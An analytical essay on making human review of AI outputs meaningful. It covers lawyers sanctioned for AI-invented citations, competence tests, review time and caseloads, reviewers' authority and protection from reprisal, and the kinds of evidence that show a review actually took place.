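A lawyer's licence already shows some knowledge of the law, and after three years of publicity, few lawyers have never heard that chatbots invent cases. In *Kaur v. Desso*, in the federal court for the Northern District of New York, the lawyer admitted that he knew this when he filed, but had rushed because of an imminent deportation. According to Thomson Reuters, the court fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a course on AI. Unless the course taught him how to check citations, it mostly covered a risk he already knew about.

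A useful course would cover more than fabricated cases. A lawyer who learned about AI errors from *Mata* may check only whether the cases exist and miss what UNC Law Library calls the "trickier" inaccuracies in citations of real ones. Knowledge of the tools also goes out of date. *Legal Hallucination* reports that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document and draw on less familiar cases that are harder to verify.

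Training could also teach better working habits. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a study of 77 people who worked with a language model into which researchers had inserted plausible falsehoods. Participants who accepted few of the falsehoods first took care to understand the task and then moved through the material in small steps, while those who accepted many tended to skip the first stage, copy whole paragraphs and return repeatedly to the model. An instructor could watch for these habits and correct them.

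A training duty would still have prevented only some of the citation failures. It might have helped Seth and the drafter in *Versant*, who were new to the tools, and given Cooper a better method. It would probably have done little for Williams, who had taken courses that touched on AI, or for Joe and Kula, who didn't read the briefs.

### What a competence clause can specify

The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose reviewers with the "necessary competence", but does not say how anyone would establish it. The easiest proof is a certificate of attendance, which shows that someone sat through a course. A clause could ask for better evidence of each part of competence:

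| Part of competence | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | A senior job title | A qualification or tested knowledge in the field of the decision |
| Tool knowledge | Attendance at a general AI course | The ability to name this tool's known failure types and the check that reveals each one |
| Checking skill | A signature on the firm's AI policy | Finding known errors in realistic outputs without rejecting the correct ones |

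EDPS offers a good starting point for training content. It recommends showing reviewers a sample of cases where the system failed, and cites research that seeing failures firsthand during training can reduce automation bias. Training should also cover how to respond to common failures, which kinds of error matter most, and what counts as a good decision when no objective answer exists. The recruiters and bankers had asked for guidance close to this last item.

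For legal citations, the list of failure types can be short and concrete. A test brief might contain a case that does not exist, a volume and page number that lead to a different case, a quotation missing from the decision, a holding stated as its opposite, and a decision that a later court overruled. The candidate would use the usual databases to mark and explain each error, since reading for flow would find almost none of them.

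The test needs enough errors to separate good reviewers from lucky ones. Suppose one reviewer catches 95% of errors on average and another catches 70%. If the test contains five errors and the pass mark is four, the weaker reviewer passes 53% of the time. With 20 errors and a pass mark of 18, the weaker reviewer passes about 4% of the time and the stronger one about 92%. The test should also include many correct citations, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

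Hiring and lending tests are harder to build because no database lists which applicants deserved the job or the loan. An employer could still prepare applications that the software is known to have mishandled, such as one scored low because the software misread the employment dates. It could also include applications with justified low scores, to identify reviewers who override the software on instinct.

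The clause should require a new test when the tool changes substantially, because the old list of failures may no longer apply. Small firms would need a bar association or regulator to supply the test, since a lawyer who practises alone can't write a fair one for their own use. A pass would show only that reviewers can find the errors when they know they are being tested. Finding out whether they keep looking would require planting errors in their ordinary work.

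## How much time a real check takes

A reviewer who can find planted errors in a test still needs enough time to look for real ones at work. The British, Californian and Colorado tests for human involvement set no minimum time or maximum caseload, and the EU AI Act covers time only if it counts as "necessary support".

The omission matters because organizations often buy AI tools to save time, and checking uses up some of the time saved. If a proper check takes nearly as long as the tool saved, the organization has to give up most of the saving or cut the check short.

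### A brief with 30 authorities

Suppose a lawyer uses AI to draft a brief that cites 30 authorities, and the tool saves five hours. Confirming that each authority exists takes one minute, or 30 minutes in all. Reading each one to see whether it supports the point takes another eight minutes, or four hours in all. The full check leaves a saving of 30 minutes:

net saving = time the tool saved − number of authorities × (minutes to confirm + minutes to read)

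All of these figures are assumptions, and eight minutes is probably too little time to read a long appellate decision. With these numbers, AI stops saving time once the brief cites 34 authorities, or once reading each one takes more than nine minutes. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Time the check adds | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 h 30 min | 30 min |
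| The brief cites 40 authorities | 6 h | −1 h |
| Reading takes 15 minutes each | 8 h | −3 h |
| The tool saves only 3 hours | 4 h 30 min | −1 h 30 min |
| Three authorities are wrong and take 20 minutes each to replace | 5 h 30 min | −30 min |
| The lawyer would have read 20 of the authorities anyway | 1 h 50 min | 3 h 10 min |
| The lawyer confirms existence and reads nothing | 30 min | 4 h 30 min |

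The last row shows why a lawyer might be tempted to skip the reading. Skipping it saves nine times as much time, and the lawyer still catches every invented case. The only errors missed are invented quotations and unsupported citations, which opponents and judges are less likely to notice.

The result also depends on what the five hours include. If they cover only the writing, and the lawyer would have read every case anyway, AI adds only the 30 minutes of looking things up. If they also include finding and reading the cases, the lawyer still has to do most of that work during the check. Claims about how much time AI saves lawyers are hard to interpret without knowing which tasks are included.

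A lawyer might compromise by reading ten of the 30 authorities, chosen at random. If three of the 30 don't support the brief, the sample has a 28% chance of containing none of them and only a 3% chance of containing all three. A lawyer who finds one bad citation should read the rest.

Concentrating on the kinds of citation that the tool tends to get wrong would be more efficient. The American Bar Association's ethics Opinion 512 allows less checking when earlier testing gives a lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. But as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out, a lawyer who can't run such tests must either check everything or accept a significant risk. Past experience with the tool is an unreliable substitute for testing, because a model's performance can change even when its version name doesn't.

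### Yuvaraj's paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, uses this trade-off to make a general argument against relying on AI in legal practice. He says that efficiency gains will be matched by a greater need to verify the output by hand, so AI's net value to lawyers will often be negligible. His reasons are that AI models have no built-in connection to the facts, that users can't see how a model reached its answer, and that lawyers have a strict duty not to mislead the court. *Caveat Lector* (2024) had already argued that a language model's speed has to be weighed against the time and staff needed to verify its output.

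Yuvaraj did not measure how long verification takes, and in a commentary for his university, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls the paradox a hypothesis. Whether a tool is worth using can depend on that missing figure. In an example from Above the Law, a tool does ten hours of research and returns 25 citations. *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* suggests that checking them could easily take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation. At the nine minutes assumed above, the check would take less than four hours and the tool would clearly be worth using.

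Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a legal practitioner's critique, complains about this lack of time-and-motion data. It argues that lawyers have always had to check other people's drafts, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing from nothing. It also says that many litigators work from summaries and recycled arguments instead of reading the cases they rely on. If so, a proper check is extra work for them, though they should have been doing it all along. A lawyer with more than thirty years' experience replied in the comments that established research methods lead to real cases, while confirming that an invented case does not exist can take quite a while.

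The word "correspondingly" is the weak part of Yuvaraj's argument, because the time a check takes depends on the number of authorities and how hard they are to read, not on how quickly the draft appeared. If a better tool saved seven hours on the same brief, the net saving would rise from 30 minutes to two and a half hours. His prediction would hold if faster drafting also led lawyers to file and cite more. Liu and colleagues provide some support for this, concluding that courts have more to verify because the number of filings and the number of citations in each are growing.

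Software could shorten the check, but probably not by enough yet. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested scored 68.8% on F1, a measure that falls when a checker misses errors or flags correct citations. Software that only confirmed whether cases exist would save at most 30 minutes of the four and a half hours. Yuvaraj therefore seems right about briefs full of unfamiliar authorities, but his conclusion is too broad for work that cites little or uses cases the lawyer already knows.

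Penalties can make a check worthwhile even when it takes all the time the AI saved. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-drafted briefs because sanctions, malpractice claims and lost reputation cost them more than checking does. In the example, skipping the reading saves four hours, worth $1,200 at $300 an hour. If getting caught would cost $20,000 in all, a lawyer who cared only about money would read the cases only if the chance of getting caught was above 6%. Many lawyers probably think the chance is lower, at least for citations to real cases.

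### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Few organizations publish how long their reviewers take, but reporters obtained figures for the American health insurer Cigna. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending four minutes on each claim would have taken about 20,000 hours, which is nearly 60 doctors working full time for the two months.

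The system, called PxDx, is much simpler than a language model. It compares the patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for that condition, and flags any mismatch. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said signing 50 took about ten seconds. Cigna told ProPublica that this description was incorrect, that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it had created the system to pay for certain routine screenings faster.

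Cost made a proper review unlikely. According to former executives, processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims without question. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than the cost of a real review, so the denials saved money only if reviewers spent little time on them.

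Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. ProPublica cites court testimony about another insurer, Aetna, that a medical director can decide 10,000 cases a year. In a working year of 2,000 hours, that allows 12 minutes per case.

Cigna's slower reviews were under time pressure too. A later ProPublica report, republished by the campaign group PNHP, describes dashboards from early 2022 that listed a "handle time" of four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do a good job in four minutes. Cigna said the dashboard had created "inadvertent confusion" and that it was reassessing its use, according to Ethical Psychology (2024).

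Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have trouble complying with state law. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna that the process might be making policyholders pay for care that their insurance should cover. Policyholders sued Cigna in July 2023. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna said the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when it is used.

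In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let some claims go ahead, including unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, according to Courthouse News. Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge* explains that the insurance plan's terms required a "medical director" to decide whether care was medically necessary. The judge dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. The two sides were still asking to extend the schedule in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so the court has not decided whether Cigna broke the law.

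Neither the plan terms nor the state rules that ProPublica describes set a minimum review time, so the dispute is about whether a doctor made the decision at all. The plaintiffs would have a much harder case if Cigna's doctors had taken 60 seconds per claim, although a minute is also very short for reading a medical file.

### Guidance that mentions time

The Dutch data protection authority comes closest to making time part of the legal test. In a consultation draft of March 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), it wrote that the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the intervention will be. It set no number because there is "no ideal time unit", and the right amount depends on the context. Instead, the draft lists questions for the organization:

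- How much time do reviewers usually have for each output?
- How does that compare with the nature of the decision?
- How many outputs do they assess on an average day?
- Is there a minimum number they have to assess?

The last question is useful because a daily target can make everything else ineffective. The draft warns that reviewers with targets may not have or take enough time to make a well-informed decision. It also cites research on content moderators at a large social network, who typically had only a few seconds for each post and whose presence mainly gave the impression of human control when there was very little.

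The authority published the final guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists "manageable workloads" among the guidance's conditions. The guidance is meant as a practical aid, but within weeks the authority applied the idea to the Dutch tax administration, which had over 100 tools for selecting cases that needed extra attention and said that people were involved in more than three quarters of them.

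In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an explanation attached to a letter of August 8, the authority told the tax administration to assess whether the human involvement was meaningful. It added that if time pressure, for example, hinders an employee, the decision may still count as solely automated. An organization that overloads its reviewers could therefore still be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR. But the authority did not say how much pressure is too much, so a tax official with five minutes per return would not know whether their review counts as meaningful.

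The EDPS is more specific about working conditions. In May 2026 it published a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for the EU's own institutions, with three items under "Time for review":

- reviewers have a maximum workload for each shift
- they do no other tasks while they are overseeing the system
- they must take "cool-down" periods if their decisions are high-stakes or emotionally demanding

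The checklist lets each institution decide the workload and the length of the breaks. The EDPS states that the checklist is a self-assessment tool and not a formal test of compliance, so an institution that ticks none of the three boxes has not necessarily broken any rule. Still, the items would be easy to turn into binding terms, because an outsider could check all three from a rota and a count of cases.

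### Ways to specify time

The most direct rule would set a minimum number of minutes per case. It would be easy to understand and would have prevented Cigna's batches. But cases vary too much for a single minimum. A reviewer may need one minute to see that an applicant lacks a required licence and forty to work out whether a gap in employment matters. Employers might also come to treat the minimum as the normal time.

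A maximum caseload is more flexible because reviewers can finish easy cases quickly and spend longer on hard ones. With seven working hours and a limit of 42 files, they have ten minutes per file on average. The limit needs to be combined with the EDPS's ban on parallel tasks, because if reviewers spend half the day answering phones, the average falls to five minutes and the employer is still within the limit. The limit should also be lower for teams that handle only difficult cases.

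Caseload limits suit a steady flow of similar decisions, but they make little sense for briefs, which a reviewer may see once a month. A deadline for handing over the draft is a better rule for briefs. The local lawyer in Delaware who received a brief at the last minute could not have done a four-and-a-half-hour check. A firm or a court could require that local counsel receive the final text two full working days before filing, and that any citation added later be checked too. The reviewer might still be busy on those two days, and emergencies, such as an imminent deportation, would need an exception.

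None of these rules will work if nobody pays for the reviewer's time. A duty to fund the hours would require the organization to show that it has enough staff for the checks it relies on:

reviewer hours needed = number of outputs × tested time per output

An employer that expects 600 applications and has found that a proper review takes ten minutes needs 100 hours of reviewers' time. If it has scheduled only four, a regulator can see the problem before any reviews begin. The duty would also force an organization to work out, before it buys a tool, whether the tool still saves money with a real check included. It would help less for a lawyer who practises alone and is short of money and time.

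An organization should set the time for a check by running a trial with seeded errors (known mistakes placed in the reviewer's work). Suppose reviewers find 90% of the errors when they have ten minutes, 85% with seven and 50% with three. Seven minutes might be enough for a decision that is easy to reverse, but three would not be. Without such a trial, the organization would have to guess, and it has a financial reason to guess low.

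For hiring, credit and insurance, the best combination seems to be a caseload limit and a duty to fund the review hours. For legal filings, a handover deadline matters more. A minimum review time is most useful as a warning sign, prompting an employer or regulator to look into any reviewer whose average falls far below the tested time.

### Minutes without attention

The obvious objection is that reviewers can spend the required time without thinking about the file. A reviewer can open it, look at a phone for ten minutes and click "approve". An employer could also program the screen to stay open for the required time. In *Lexos*, Joe and Kula never started reading, so extra minutes would not have helped them. Attention may not be enough either. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and the chatbot's errors still lowered their scores.

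A time rule can remove one reason for skipping the check. If a bank clerk has to clear 200 files a day, reading them properly means missing the target. If the clerk may clear at most 42 a day, skimming no longer gets more files done. Some people will still skim out of boredom. A reviewer who may go home after the last file also has a reason to rush, so the employer should fix the length of the shift as well.

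Time records are also much better evidence of a bad review than of a good one. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so that figure is strong evidence that no review took place, while ten minutes shows only that the reviewer could have read the file.

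## Who has the authority to refuse an AI output

A reviewer who has the time and skill to find a mistake must also be able to stop it. Laws usually call this "authority", but the word doesn't distinguish between formal power, practical freedom and responsibility. Formal power is the right to reject or change an output, for example under a court rule or a job description. Practical freedom means the reviewer can object without losing pay, work or a manager's goodwill. Responsibility means the reviewer answers for the result.

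A person can have any one of these without the other two:

- A credit analyst may overturn any score, but her manager challenges every override and her bonus shrinks with each one. If she lets a wrong refusal through, the bank answers for it. She has only formal power.
- A clerk in a benefits office can't change the software's decisions, but his manager welcomes his doubts and often acts on them. Nobody blames him for the decisions that stand. He has only practical freedom.
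- A housing officer's name appears on warnings that software sends to tenants before she sees them. She can't stop them, her managers punish staff who complain about the software, and she takes the blame when a warning goes to the wrong person. She has only responsibility.

In *Mata*, LoDuca answered to the court for the filing and could have declined to sign it. Refusing would probably have risked no more than an awkward conversation with an old colleague.

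### The assumption that reviewers can refuse

According to a 2025 EDPS analysis, one flawed assumption about human oversight is that the people overseeing a system have the authority to decide. They may hesitate to overrule the system because they fear the consequences, particularly if it later turns out to have been right. They may also feel unqualified to challenge software that works on specialised data.

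The EDPS defines an "operator" as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. An employee without that authority is not an operator, even if the file names them. This is a good standard, but an employer can appear to meet it by adding a sentence to a job description. Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act has a similar weakness, because it requires the provider to enable overrides but doesn't stop a manager from discouraging them.

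The main example in the analysis is the grading of English school exams in 2020. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm based on each school's past results to standardise grades for GCSEs and A-levels, which pupils normally take at about 16 and 18. According to EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered most. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

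In this example, an advisory group lacked formal power over a whole system. The example is less useful for understanding an employee who reviews individual cases, because advisory groups normally only advise, and nobody had told this group's members that they could refuse a grade.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers had the formal power to override the category but little freedom to do so in practice. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Advisers also had too many cases and no clear guidelines on when to override. A law that protects only advisers leaves their managers with the same reason to pressure them.

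Reprisals can be implicit. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed notices without a proper review. The EDPS discusses this as a problem with reviewers' intentions. It could equally be a lack of practical freedom, because an employee who checked each notice would have missed the target.

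### Blame without control

The housing officer in the example above is a "moral crumple zone", a term from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest person may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was losing it. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Plant managers had also let a recurring problem with clogged filters continue. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

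Elish finds the same pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control to the pilots, two of whom had mostly flown planes that required more monitoring than steering. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that model.

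Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, and the argument is about more than scapegoating. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed by that standard. An oversight mandate could similarly allow a provider that supplied an override button and a bank that appointed a trained reviewer to blame the reviewer for not pressing it.

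*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to a person who reviews 300 of an AI system's proposals a day. In a seven-hour day, that leaves 84 seconds for each. The paper argues that legal accountability stays with the organization and that such a reviewer's approvals are evidence of badly designed oversight. It notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an AI agent acts for and the person who reviews the agent.

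Blame does not always fall on the operator, however. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and that investigators had assigned fault before the public heard about it. Elish's article deals with public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, so it can't show that courts treat reviewers unfairly.

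### Whether the idea fits the citation cases

It mostly does not fit the lawyers who signed. They could have looked up the cited decisions and chosen not to file the brief. The Air France pilots had a few minutes amid conflicting alarms, while LoDuca had almost six weeks between Avianca's warning and filing the excerpts from ChatGPT.

Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a case in which the people involved had even more authority. A partner with eleven years' experience put text from ChatGPT into a brief, knowing that other partners, including the lead counsel, would review it. They reviewed it but left in a false citation. The lead counsel pointed out that it was only one of 58. A sample could easily have missed it, since a reviewer who checked ten at random would have had about a 17% chance of finding it, but any of these partners could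 have insisted on a full check.

It is harder to say whether people lower in the hierarchy have this authority. Doell, the associate in *Lexos*, could formally refuse to sign but had little practical freedom to do so, and Judge Robinson recognized this by not fining him. Local counsel exist partly so that someone can refuse, yet a local lawyer who refuses may lose future work from the firm that drafted the brief. Neither Cooper nor the Mississippi lawyers in *Withers* seem to have given this risk as their reason for not refusing.

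The best candidate for a crumple zone is a law clerk in Utah. *Law clerk fired over ChatGPT use after firm’s filing used AI hallucinations* reports that the clerk's firm had no formal or informal policy against using ChatGPT at the time. The lawyers accepted responsibility in court, and the judge took this into account. The clerk lost a job over a filing that lawyers were supposed to check, but the clerk had used ChatGPT and so had some control over what happened.

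LLRX's *It’s Not the AI. It’s the Lawyer* claims, from a commentator's impression rather than a count, that lawyers often blame clerks, paralegals, junior lawyers and interns, "real and fictitious". The profession's rules instead put more responsibility on the people with the most power. In ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations*, the ethics lawyer Pera recalls an early boss who checked associates' work by pulling every cited case in the library. Pera doesn't always do that but says "it's my responsibility if I don't".

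Some judges now also expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's nonexistent citations but did not sanction him, ABA Journal reports. A lawyer can alert the court to false citations but can't withdraw an opponent's brief, so this lawyer had some responsibility for checking the citations without the power to refuse them.

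The citation failures therefore show that authority is not enough if the person who has it never examines the output. They give little evidence about reviewers who want to object and can't, because no one in *Lexos*, *Withers* or *Johnson* seems to have spotted a false citation and then failed to get it removed. Court files would rarely reveal a reviewer who objected, since a junior who persuades a supervisor to delete a citation leaves nothing for a court to find, and one who is overruled has good reason to keep quiet. A legislator couldn't safely conclude from these cases that reviewers don't need protection, and the Polish advisers clearly did need it.

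### Protection under the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), seems to have the strongest wording on this point. It covers companies that organize work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing. Article 10(2) requires them to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions about workers. These staff must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including authority to override the software. They must also have "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions.

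The EU AI Act requires deployers to give reviewers authority and support but doesn't mention reprisals. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, notes that the EU's Platform Work Directive requires an evaluation of the effects of automated decisions at least every two years. Under Article 10(5) of the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Uber's temporary suspensions of drivers, as the Dutch regulator described them, would break that rule.

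The protection from dismissal in Article 10(5) covers only people whose job is to oversee and evaluate the impact of automated decisions. The employee who decides whether to suspend a courier may have a different job, and so lack that protection. Article 11 requires platforms to provide a contact person who can explain a decision. It also requires that person to have competence, training and authority, but it doesn't repeat the protection from dismissal.

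The scope of the protection is also unclear. It should cover an honest but mistaken override, since otherwise reviewers would act only when certain. It presumably doesn't cover someone who approves everything unread, since that person is hardly exercising the function. Proof could be a bigger problem. Suppose a reviewer reinstates 30 of 100 suspended couriers and the platform then declines to renew her contract, saying it needs fewer staff. "Other adverse treatment" is broad enough to include this, but Article 10 doesn't specify who must prove the reason.

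For most reviewers these questions are still theoretical. Member states had to write the directive into national law by December 2, 2026, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) gives the same total. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had listed the same countries except Lithuania.

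Haász adds that about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". Until they do, a reviewer at a private platform in one of the other 23 states generally can't enforce Article 10 against the employer. Article 10 won't protect reviewers at banks, hospitals and job centres even then.

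### Penalties for letting an error through

Protection makes it cheaper for a reviewer to object. Legislators could instead make it more expensive not to, by penalising reviewers who accept wrong outputs. Suppose a reviewer has looked at an output, is unsure about it and cares only about the personal consequences of a mistake. That reviewer will override when:

chance that the output is wrong > cost of a mistaken override ÷ (cost of a mistaken override + cost of a mistaken acceptance)

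| What mistakes cost the reviewer | The reviewer overrides if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost the same | 50% |
| A mistaken override costs nine times as much | 90% |
| A mistaken acceptance costs nine times as much | 10% |
| A mistaken override costs nothing | 0% |

Where managers punish correct overrides as well, as some in Poland may have done, the reviewer might never override at all.

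Heavy penalties for accepting a faulty output can also encourage reviewers to reject anything doubtful. This does little harm in a legal brief, where the lawyer can leave out a suspicious case. It does much more harm when the output recommends approving a loan, because a nervous reviewer will turn down people who deserved one. Stronger personal penalties are therefore better suited to citations than to most other decisions.

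The formula applies only to reviewers who have checked the output. For those who skip the check, a penalty has to make checking worthwhile. If getting caught costs $20,000, the lawyer who saves $1,200 by not reading the cases comes out ahead only when the chance of detection is below 6%. Raising the cost to $100,000 lowers that threshold to 1.2%.

American courts have been trying something like this, with discouraging results. Liu and colleagues call sanctions reactive and uneven, and report that judges escalated them after finding that milder ones had not deterred lawyers. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a lawyer who had to pay the other side more than $55,000 in fees and was referred by the court to the Alabama State Bar. It also counts more than 220 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026.

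Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law. By October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cited a public tracker with 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from that year. Wilson filed her second round of invented cases while she was still waiting to learn her penalty in *Withers*.

None of this proves that penalties fail. AI use has grown, and the count leaves out lawyers who started checking because they feared penalties. Many filers had no lawyer, so the threat of a bar referral could not have deterred them. The quarterly totals fell during 2026 as penalties became harsher, although Charlotin mostly credits better tools. Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that federal courts should have to publish aggregate figures on AI-related sanctions because no reliable central record exists. Without such a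 record, nobody can properly compare strict courts with lenient ones.

The type of error may be changing too. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the errors are now often false quotes or statements of law "attributed to real cases". Fear of sanctions could explain this if it leads lawyers to quickly confirm that each case exists but not to read it. Tools that search a database before answering would produce the same pattern.

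There is better evidence that courts reward candour, which matters because an early admission limits the damage. In *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have*, Belanger (2025) reviewed 23 cases in which courts had sanctioned lawyers. Judges in many of them noted that admitting AI use was the simplest way to avoid or reduce a penalty. The Ninth Circuit has since written that there is "no upside to denying" AI use, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. However, if the penalty for an honest mistake became ruinous, a lawyer would have less to lose by lying.

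The Conversation's *Hallucinated cases are affecting lawyers’ careers* argues that sanctions are not enough and that junior lawyers need training. Juniors are also the wrong people to punish most heavily, because they often have the least freedom to object. A bank employee who has to clear 300 files a day is in the same position. Fining that employee would create the crumple zone that Elish describes, while the manager who set the quota would pay nothing. Personal penalties make sense for a lawyer who controls the filing, but the employer should pay when it controls the workload.

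For the lawyers, raising the chance of a penalty is probably more important than raising its size. A 50% chance of a $1,000 fine costs a careless lawyer $500 on average, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50,000 fine costs $50.

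## How to show that a review took place

Courts and regulators can raise the chance of a penalty only if they can tell whether a reviewer checked. A signature doesn't show this, because a reviewer can sign without checking. In *Mata*, for example, LoDuca signed without reading every case.

Suppose that 70% of lawyers check their citations and that all of them sign. A judge who sees a signature should still put the chance of a check at 70%. Now suppose the judge also asks for a search history, which 95% of the lawyers who checked can produce and 5% of the others manage to fake. A lawyer who produces one has very probably done the check:

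(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05) ≈ 98%

Evidence of review is strong when it is much harder to produce without a check than with one. A signature shows who answers for the document, and a certification order can make it easier to punish someone who signs falsely. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that a federal appeals court has adopted a rule requiring human review of all filings that use AI. The court will need more than a signature to know whether the review happened.

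| Evidence | What it can show | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who answers for the document | Sign without reading |
| Log of sources opened | That someone opened the right documents, and when | Open every link and read nothing |
| Copies of the cited authorities | That the authorities exist | Attach them unread, or attach invented text |
| Override rate | That the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the software | Override a few outputs at random |
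| Second review of a sample | How many errors the first reviewer missed | Show the second reviewer the first one's answers |
| Seeded errors | What share of known errors the reviewer catches | Warn the reviewer, or plant only obvious errors |

### Logs and copies

An accurate log may not be enough to settle a legal question. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record can establish a fact only if it labels events in terms that match the legal category and includes the relation the answer depends on. For example, a log might show that software refused a loan at 3:10 p.m. and that nobody has altered the entry since. To show that a person could have stopped the refusal, the log would also need to record who had the authority to stop it at that moment and how long they had to act.

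The same applies to citations. A log showing that a lawyer opened *Liquid Dynamics* on Westlaw doesn't connect the decision to the sentence in the brief that relies on it. A better log would list each citation with the passage that supports it, the name of the person who found the passage, and when they found it. The ICO's draft advice to record how a reviewer was involved would be more useful with this level of detail.

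Even a well-designed log can be false, and Janssen concedes that such a log improves "legibility, not truthfulness". Janssen plans to test the argument by giving three groups of experts the same cases with progressively richer records, but has not reported results.

Copies of the authorities are easier for an outsider to use, since a judge or opponent can open them immediately. The court in *Mata* demanded copies and received excerpts from ChatGPT, so the copies need to come from an official source or an established database. Marking the relevant passage in each copy would help more, because a lawyer can attach 30 decisions without reading them but has to look inside each one to find a passage to mark.

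### Override rates and second reviews

Override rates are cheap to collect, but they mean little unless the organization knows roughly how often the software is wrong. If it does, the override rate sets an upper limit on the reviewer's performance:

share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ software's error rate

If a hiring tool is wrong about 10% of applicants and a manager overrides 1% of its scores, the manager catches at most a tenth of the errors. But a manager who overrides 10% may be correcting every error or changing scores that were right.

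The EDPS checklist of May 2026 gives override frequency and error detection rate as examples of performance indicators that management should review. It also calls for recording and analysing every override. A high override rate may be a sign of poor software rather than careful review, since the EDPS advises institutions not to deploy a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly.

A second reviewer can show whether the overrides were right. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people, the checklist calls for more than one person to oversee them independently, with a documented way to settle disagreements. It also recommends auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. In recruitment, an audit of only the successful candidates would miss everyone a manager rejected after a glance at a red rating.

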